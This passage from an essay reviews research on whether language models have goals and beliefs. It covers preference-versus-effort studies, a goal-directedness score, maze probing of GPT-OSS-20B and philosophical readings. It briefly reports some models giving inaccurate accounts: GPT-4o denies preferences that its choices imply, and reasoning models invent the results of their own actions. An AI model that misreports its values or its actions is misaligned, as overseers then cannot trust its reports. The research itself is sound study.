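A defender of the utilities could reply that the models didn't believe the sponsor's promise. Someone who wants an outcome but thinks her essay can't affect it has no reason to write a better essay, so the rationality premise would also predict no difference. The last row is evidence against this reply, because the promise of harmful funding did change the work. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so a harmful phrase might lower quality whether or not the model "believes" the promise. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to measure both what the model expects to follow from winning and which outcomes it chooses.

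Other studies that Zhou and Ackerman review have mixed results. Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences predicted which charities they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Xu and colleagues (2025) found that models often endorse a position and then act inconsistently with it. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly, even though its choices between outcomes imply that it does.

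### Goals that the user supplies

People who use language models mostly care about a different kind of goal, the one they put in the prompt. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities to achieve such a goal. Their score is:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

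Unlike MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which compares predictions, this one separates how hard a model tries from how capable it is. In one task, a model has to choose two blocks from a set and stack them into the tallest tower it can. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is slightly off. Suppose there are four blocks with random heights between 5 and 10 centimetres. On average, two blocks picked at random add up to 15 centimetres, and the tallest two add up to 17. If a model measures well enough to average 16.8 but only reaches 16.2, its score is its actual gain over random picking (1.2) divided by the gain it was capable of (1.8), or 0.67.

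Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing it on each part of the task separately. Every model took fewer measurements of a block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The parcel derivation assumed that an agent does what it intends and is able to do. An observer who relied on that assumption here would have wrongly predicted that the model would measure again, because it was able to and had written that it should.

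The scores carried over to new tasks to some extent. Models that scored high on one task tended to score high on the others, and most of them also persisted longer in rebuilding a tower that kept falling down. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but the models still fell short of full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All the models tested are now out of date, and the study left out models that reason at length before answering because those models kept making up the results of their own actions. Developers may also have trained the models to finish quickly, in which case a low score could reflect a competing goal instead of a weak one.

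In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also looked inside a model. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small model whose weights OpenAI has published, a text map of a maze and told it to reach a goal square. The goal predicted the model's behaviour well in new layouts. Rotating or reflecting the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance, but it did worse in larger and more complicated mazes.

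The model also picked up keys it didn't need. When a door blocked the way, it always fetched the key. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Describing the model as wanting to reach the goal square doesn't predict these detours. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from descriptions of games that keys are worth having.

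They then trained a second, much smaller network to reconstruct the maze from the language model's internal activity, and treated the reconstruction as the model's beliefs about where things were. On average, 82.5 per cent of the language model's moves were the best ones given these beliefs. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9 per cent were correct in the reconstructed one. People explain a driver's wrong turning in the same way when she misremembers the map.

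However, an observer who followed Dennett's advice and assumed the model's beliefs were true would have predicted its moves more accurately than one who used the reconstructed maze, perhaps because the reconstruction was blurry. Averaged over the five maze sizes, about 87 per cent of the model's moves were the best ones in the real maze. It is also unclear whether the reconstructed beliefs cause the moves, because altering the model's internal activity changed what it did only when the researchers altered every layer of the network at once.

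### Four readings

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that values have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives a more general argument for taking such ascriptions literally:

1. If we can explain a system's behaviour much better by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals than by any other means, this is evidence that it really is one. In the same way, the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists.
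2. Some AI systems are, or may become, so complex that no other explanation of what they do is practical.
3. We would then have good reason to think that those systems are agents.

List's standard excludes thermostats and chess computers because their behavior has simpler explanations. He doesn't claim to settle whether any current system has free will, which he thinks also requires alternatives to choose from and control over the choice. He uses an argument by Levinstein and Herrmann to answer the objection that language models only reproduce statistical patterns. They argue that training rewards a model only for predicting text, but an accurate picture of the world helps it do that, so training may produce internal states that function as beliefs.

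The second step is the weak point. Nobody can explain next month's weather molecule by molecule, but that doesn't mean the weather has goals. An explanation based on beliefs and goals has to succeed in its own right, and it has to predict behaviour better than rough rules do, as well as better than descriptions of the weights. One such rule is that the model writes better when urged to do well. That rule predicted the quality of the essays when the fitted utilities didn't.

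Under List's test, a mental state controls an action if the action would change without that state and would still occur with it in similar circumstances. A goal in the prompt partly passes this test, since moving the goal square changes where GPT-OSS-20B goes. But by the same test, the preferences that Zhou and Ackerman measured do not control effort.

On another view, which Ajayi and colleagues trace to Shanahan and colleagues (2023), a language model plays characters. The beliefs and goals belong to whichever character the conversation has called up, as jealousy belongs to Othello and not to the actor. This fits the way preferences shift between a news article and a video script. Other studies that Ajayi and colleagues cite have found stable internal patterns that correspond to particular characters, so the model's behavior isn't arbitrary. If so, an observer could predict a model well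 as long as it stays in character.

Others use mental terms without deciding whose beliefs and goals they are describing. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post from the time of GPT-4, argues that describing what a model "knows" and is "trying" to do helps people write prompts, while knowing about its hardware or network layers hardly does. A commenter replied that this helps less than it seems to. People say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm without expecting it to plan ahead, because they have learned separately what thermostats do. They will also have to learn separately what language models do, because they can't learn it from the word "wants".

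Páez, writing about robots, is more worried that ascribing mental states to machines misleads people. He warns that the sense of understanding it gives them can vanish as soon as the machine does something unexpected. The competition experiment shows how this could happen. Someone who learned that a model "values" one cause over another would naturally expect it to work harder for that cause, but it did not.

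The evidence gives each view some support, in different situations. Describing a model by its goals is useful shorthand when the user has just stated the goal and the model can do the task. It misleads when an observer assumes that a preference shown in multiple-choice questions will hold in other work. These predictions differ little whether the goal belongs to the model or to a character it plays, until something changes the character.

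### Which system, and for how long

Suppose a language model gives five o'clock as the post office's closing time. A user tells it that the post office now closes at six, and the model uses six in its plans for the rest of the conversation. When another user asks in a new conversation, the model gives five again. A third user asks for a story about a postmaster who lies about his hours, and the model writes that the post office closes at noon.

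Suppose a language model says that the post office closes at five, and a user corrects it. Whether the model still believes this depends on what "the model" refers to. If it means the weights, the belief remains, because a conversation doesn't normally change them. If it means the weights together with the text of that conversation, the belief changed when the user made the correction. If the model is also writing dialogue for a postmaster, what that character says isn't evidence of either belief. An observer who doesn't specify which of these they are describing can't predict what the model will write next.

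List ascribes agency to the whole running system, not to the computer it runs on. He compares a model waiting for a prompt to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant. The comparison works when someone leaves a conversation and later returns to it. It works less well for a new conversation, because the animal wakes up with its memories, while the model starts without the earlier text unless its developers have given it a way to store that text.

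A description of a model's weights has to cover every conversation they could produce, so *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes treating a model as a population instead of a person. On this view, a model has a range of values, and the context and the model's reasoning affect how likely each one is to appear. This kind of description can predict what share of a model's news articles will favour a certain policy, but predicting a particular article also requires the prompt.

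The time of measurement matters even within a single answer. Using GPT-OSS-20B's activity from just before it began to reason, Arghal and colleagues reconstructed about 75 per cent of the maze's squares correctly. Using activity from just after it finished reasoning, they got only 60 per cent right, but they could decode the model's next move more easily.
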